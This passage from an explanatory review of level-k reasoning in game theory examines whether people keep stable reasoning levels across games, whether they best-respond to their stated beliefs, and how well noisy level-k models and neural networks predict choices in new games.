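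Each treatment had only 11 to 19 students, and each student played 60 rounds with feedback, so most of these choices were not initial responses. In the public treatments with a high *r*, students who followed a level usually stayed at that level or moved up. In the private treatments, students who began by following a level often dropped to a lower one or stopped following any.

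## Do people keep the same level, and does the model predict new games?

Shapiro and colleagues' students often changed level during the experiment, and some stopped following any level. That is a problem if a level is a trait that a person has, but not if levels only describe how a group plays. Researchers use the model to make three separate claims:

- Each person has a level that she takes with her from game to game.
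- The share of people at each level stays the same, even if individuals change places.
- A model fitted to some games predicts how people will play others.

Suppose 60% of players are at L1 and 40% at L2 in every game, but each player draws a new level at random each time. A researcher who knows these shares can predict what the group will do, but knowing a player's level in one game doesn't help predict that player's choice in the next. About 52% of players would still have the same level in any two games by chance.

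### Does each person have her own level?

Georganas, Healy and Weber (2015), in *On the persistence of strategic sophistication*, tested whether people keep the same level across two families of games. The families were four "undercutting" games, which resemble the 11–20 game, and six two-person guessing games of the kind that Costa-Gomes and Crawford used. If levels are a stable trait, a person's estimated level in one family should help to predict her level in the other. There was no correlation between the estimated levels in the two families. The ranking of players did not carry over either, so knowing that Ann had a higher level than Bob in one family did not help to predict who would have the higher level in the other.

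Individual levels persisted moderately within the undercutting games but not at all within the guessing games. Short tests of intelligence and strategic ability mostly failed to predict subjects' levels. Georganas and colleagues also had subjects play each game against a random opponent, against the best scorer on the tests and against the worst. Some subjects changed their choices against the best scorer, but neither subjects' own scores nor their levels predicted which ones did.

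Earlier evidence that people keep the same level looked stronger, partly because researchers used a weaker test. Stahl and Wilson estimated each subject's type from nine games and then checked it against three more. They counted 35 of 48 subjects as stable, but they required only a 15% probability, based on the later games, that a subject was still the same type. Camerer told Georganas and colleagues about a stronger result from 22 similar games. People's average levels in the first half explained 37% of the variation in the second half, a correlation of about 0.6. People may therefore keep roughly the same level across similar games but not across different ones.

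Training may also matter. Georganas and colleagues' subjects made the exact guesses that level-k predicts much less often than Costa-Gomes and Crawford's did. The earlier subjects had read longer instructions and passed a test on calculating best responses, which may have prompted some of them to reason in levels. Georganas and colleagues also changed the payoffs in one guessing game so that some choices were best whatever the opponent did. Very few people chose them, and the overall pattern of guesses barely changed, so most players can't have been calculating best responses to any belief. Georganas and colleagues conclude that level-k reasoning is one of several rules of thumb, and that only some games prompt it.

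### Why a stable person can look unstable

Researchers can miscount a player's steps if they assume the wrong starting point. In the two-thirds game, a guess of 22 is L2 if L0 averages 50 but L1 if L0 averages 33. Someone who always takes one step will therefore seem to change level if her starting point differs from one game to the next.

If everyone's starting point shifted in the same way, the whole group would seem to move up a level but players would keep their ranking, whereas shifts that differ from person to person change the ranking too. The 11–20 game allows even larger errors, because someone who always chooses 19 for a safe payoff would be classified as L1 in the Basic version and L9 in the Extreme version. The standard assumption that L0 always chooses 20 is also doubtful in the Extreme version, because Wang and colleagues found that students' beliefs about L0 differed significantly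 from it.

Classification errors also weaken correlations. Suppose half of a group always reasons at L1 and the other half always at L2, and a researcher identifies each person's level correctly 80% of the time in each game. The correlation between measured levels in two games is then only (2 × 0.8 − 1)² = 0.36, even though nobody changes level.

A person's level can also change for a good reason, because she expects different things from her opponents in different games. Experimenters at National Taiwan University tried to remove this variation by having 293 students play against computers. They told the students that the computers would play to earn as much as possible, on the assumption that everyone else did too and that everyone believed this about the computers. In another part of the experiment, the students played against choices that other students had made earlier.

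The two families of games were guessing games, as before, and "ring games", in which four players sit in an imaginary circle and each player's payoff depends on her own choice and her neighbour's. The last player has an option that is best whatever her neighbour does. The third player can work out her own best choice from that, the second from the third's, and the first from the second's. Each student played every position, so the experimenters could see how far back she could reason. They needed no L0, because they counted how many rounds of eliminating bad options a student's choices would survive.

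Of the 293 students, 249 reached at least as high a level against the computers as against other students' choices. Against the computers, 38% had the same level in both families of games, and statistical tests rejected the hypothesis that the two levels were unrelated. When students faced other students' choices, the tests did not reject that hypothesis. Unstable beliefs about opponents therefore seem to explain some of the instability in earlier experiments.

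But this result gives only limited support for a fixed level. Of the 112 students who kept the same level against the computers, 52 were at the highest level in both families, so they had solved the games completely. Most students at L2 in the ring games dropped to L1 in the guessing games, and nobody was at L3 in both. L2 and L3 are the levels that distinguish the model from simpler accounts, in which some people find the equilibrium and others only avoid obviously bad options.

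*Does Level-k Behavior Imply Level-k Thinking?* used ring games to separate players' reasoning ability from their beliefs about their opponents. To respond equally well in the sequential version, players had to reason one step further than in the simultaneous version. More than half of the L2 and L3 subjects could not do this, which suggests that they had reached the limit of their ability. The others could reason further and had presumably stopped because of what they expected from their opponents. Two people with the same measured level may therefore behave differently once they learn more about their opponents.

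### Are the shares at each level stable?

The evidence that the share of players at each level stays stable is somewhat better. In both families of games that Georganas and colleagues studied, the overall mix of levels resembled the mix in earlier studies. The mix was also very similar across the undercutting games, but it varied a lot across the guessing games. Georganas and colleagues note that Camerer and colleagues' Poisson cognitive hierarchy model fits only slightly worse when the average level is held constant across games.

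Changes in the share of players at each level affect some predictions about coordination more than others. In a stag hunt with a uniform L0, every level from L1 up makes the same choice, so the mix of levels hardly affects the prediction if few players are L0. In Battle of the Sexes, raising the share of players at odd levels from 62% to 80% lowers the predicted coordination rate from 47% to 32%.

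None of these experiments measured levels in a coordination game, so researchers have to take the share of players at each level from other games and assume it still applies.

### Do people act on their own beliefs?

In level-k models, people can have wrong beliefs, but they choose the best response to those beliefs, apart from slips. Experimenters can test this by asking players what they expect their opponents to do.

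In *Investigating the failure to best respond in experimental games* (2019), Alempaki, Colman and colleagues tried to make best-responding as easy as possible. They gave 100 students at the University of Nottingham eight games with three options per player. In each game, students first ranked the possible pairs of payoffs, then estimated how many of ten opponents would choose each option, and finally made their own choice with both sets of answers still on the screen.

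The students chose the best response to their own stated beliefs only 54% of the time, compared with the 33% that random choice would produce. Earlier experiments, including the one by Costa-Gomes and Weizsäcker, had found rates between 54% and 67%. A rate of 54% would result if just 31% of the students always best-responded and the rest chose at random.

Students made fewer mistakes when mistakes were more costly, as models with logit errors assume. But when they did make one, they gave up an average of £2 in expected earnings, in games that paid at most £10. They were especially likely to reject the best response if it could lead to the lowest payoff in the game. Hunting stag carries the same risk, so this tendency could keep some people from doing it even when they think their partner will probably join them.

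Concern for other people's payoffs explained little. When Alempaki and colleagues used each student's ranking of the payoff pairs instead of her earnings, the rate rose from 54% to 57%, and to 61% among the 44 students who disliked unequal payoffs. The preliminary questions didn't seem to change behaviour, since 94 other students who skipped them made similar choices.

The students' beliefs about their opponents also seemed to reflect one more step of reasoning than their own choices did. On average, they gave a 52% probability to an opponent making the L1 choice, which would favour an L2 reply. Yet 50% of their own choices matched L1 and 41% matched L2 (some matched both). Costa-Gomes and Weizsäcker had found the same mismatch. The students may not have fully trusted their estimates, or the beliefs they reported may not have been the ones that guided their choices.

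People best-respond more often when the experimenter gives them a simple belief about their opponents. In *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games* (2025), 59 of 72 subjects best-responded in a guessing game against computers that chose numbers uniformly at random. Finding the best response in that game takes little more than one multiplication, whereas Alempaki and colleagues' students had to weigh three options against three probabilities.

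Some people hold the beliefs that the model gives to L1 players. In *Identifying level-k reasoning in repeated games* (2026), people estimated how likely an opponent was to use each of ten strategies, such as always defecting or copying the other player's last move. In the first game, the largest of twelve clusters of similar beliefs contained 56 people, who gave every strategy a 10% chance. An L1 player with a uniform L0 would believe the same, but people might also spread their answers evenly because they have no idea what to expect.

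### How well do the models predict new games?

Researchers guard against overfitting by scoring a model only on held-out games, which they did not use to estimate its parameters. Wright and Leyton-Brown keep all the choices from one game together when they split their data, so a model can't score well by fitting some people's choices in a game and predicting other people's choices in that game.

In their earlier comparisons, a cognitive hierarchy with logit errors predicted best. Its three parameters set the average level, the precision of people's choices and the number of extra L0 players. But the games came from ten experiments, and researchers had often chosen them to make a point. One experiment, for example, paired games where people played close to equilibrium with slight variations where they did not. A model that predicts these games well might do worse on more ordinary ones.

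*Capturing the complexity of human strategic decision-making with machine learning* (Zhu, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) used a much broader set of games. The set contained 1,208 computer-generated games with two options per player, and people played each game in both roles, which made 2,416 separate choice problems. The 4,673 participants each played 20 games without feedback, for a total of 93,460 choices.

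Zhu and colleagues then trained a neural network, a program that learns patterns from examples, to predict what share of people would choose each option. The network received the eight payoffs in a game but no theory about how people reason. Its accuracy on held-out games gives a rough measure of how predictable the choices are. To score a behavioural model, Zhu and colleagues calculated how far it closes the gap between random prediction and the network:

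completeness = (error of random prediction − error of model) / (error of random prediction − error of network).

They made a similar calculation with the correlation between predictions and choices, and averaged the two. Zhu and colleagues list the squared errors in the supplement to their 2024 preprint, and the last column below converts these to typical errors in percentage points.

| Model | Completeness | Typical error |
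|---|---|---|
| Random prediction | 0% | 29.6 |
| Nash equilibrium | 22% | 40.3 |
| Level 1 with errors and risk aversion | 82% | 14.8 |
| Level 2 with errors, belief noise and risk aversion | 86% | 13.5 |
| Quantal response equilibrium with belief noise and risk aversion | 86% | 13.5 |
| Level 2, with networks setting the noise for each game | 96% | 10.4 |
| Mixture of levels, with networks setting the mixture and the noise | 97% | 9.8 |
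| Neural network alone | 100% | 8.5 |

"Belief noise" means players may think their opponents are more or less error-prone than themselves. Nash equilibrium scores above zero only because Zhu and colleagues judged it by correlation alone. Its typical error is larger than that of random prediction, because it often predicts that everyone will choose the same option when many do not.

The network's score is close to the best a model could achieve. Only about 39 people faced each choice problem, so even a model that used the true probabilities would typically miss the observed share by 6 or 7 percentage points.

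Noisy level-k models therefore captured more than four fifths of what the network could predict, with only a few parameters. This is weak evidence that people reason in levels, because quantal response equilibrium, in which players have no levels, did just as well when Zhu and colleagues gave it the same belief noise and risk aversion. When networks set its noise for each game, it reached 95%, compared with 96% for level 2. Most of the improvement over Nash equilibrium seems to come from allowing for errors, which both kinds of model do.

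The networks helped mainly by letting the amount of noise vary from game to game. Letting the mixture of levels vary as well raised completeness by only one point. Zhu and colleagues take this as a sign that best responses are harder for people to identify in some games than in others. They then built an index of complexity from features of the payoff table. A game scores higher if its equilibrium takes more steps of reasoning to find or the two players' largest possible payoffs are further apart, and lower if one equilibrium gives both players the most they can earn.

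In a second experiment, 1,008 new participants played 500 new games. Models fitted to the first experiment ranked in nearly the same order of accuracy, with typical errors of 12.6 points for noisy level 2, 12.9 for noisy quantal response equilibrium and 8.5 for the network. People took longer and felt less sure of their choices in games that scored higher on the complexity index, but the correlations were weak (0.23 and 0.24).

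### How many of the games were coordination games?

Only one of Alempaki and colleagues' eight games had more than one equilibrium. In Zhu and colleagues' first experiment, the numbers of games they generated of each kind imply the following breakdown of the 2,416 choice problems:

| What the player faced | Choice problems | Share |
|---|---|---|
| One of her own options was better whatever her opponent did | 920 | 38% |
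| Only her opponent had such an option | 704 | 29% |
| Neither player did, so the game had two equilibria without randomising | 792 | 33% |

In the first group, a player can choose well without thinking about her opponent. In the second, an L2 player should find the equilibrium, because she expects her opponent to take the obviously better option. Only the last group requires players to choose between equilibria, and it includes both stag hunts and games like Battle of the Sexes. The completeness scores combine all three groups, so a model could score above 80% and still predict coordination games poorly.

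If networks set the noise, even a high score on coordination games alone would need careful interpretation. In Dal Bó and colleagues' riskier stag hunts, about half of the students hunted stag, although no L1 player should. A network could match that share by setting the noise so high that the model predicts a nearly random choice. That prediction would be accurate even if every student chose deliberately, with half hunting stag as team reasoners and half playing safe.
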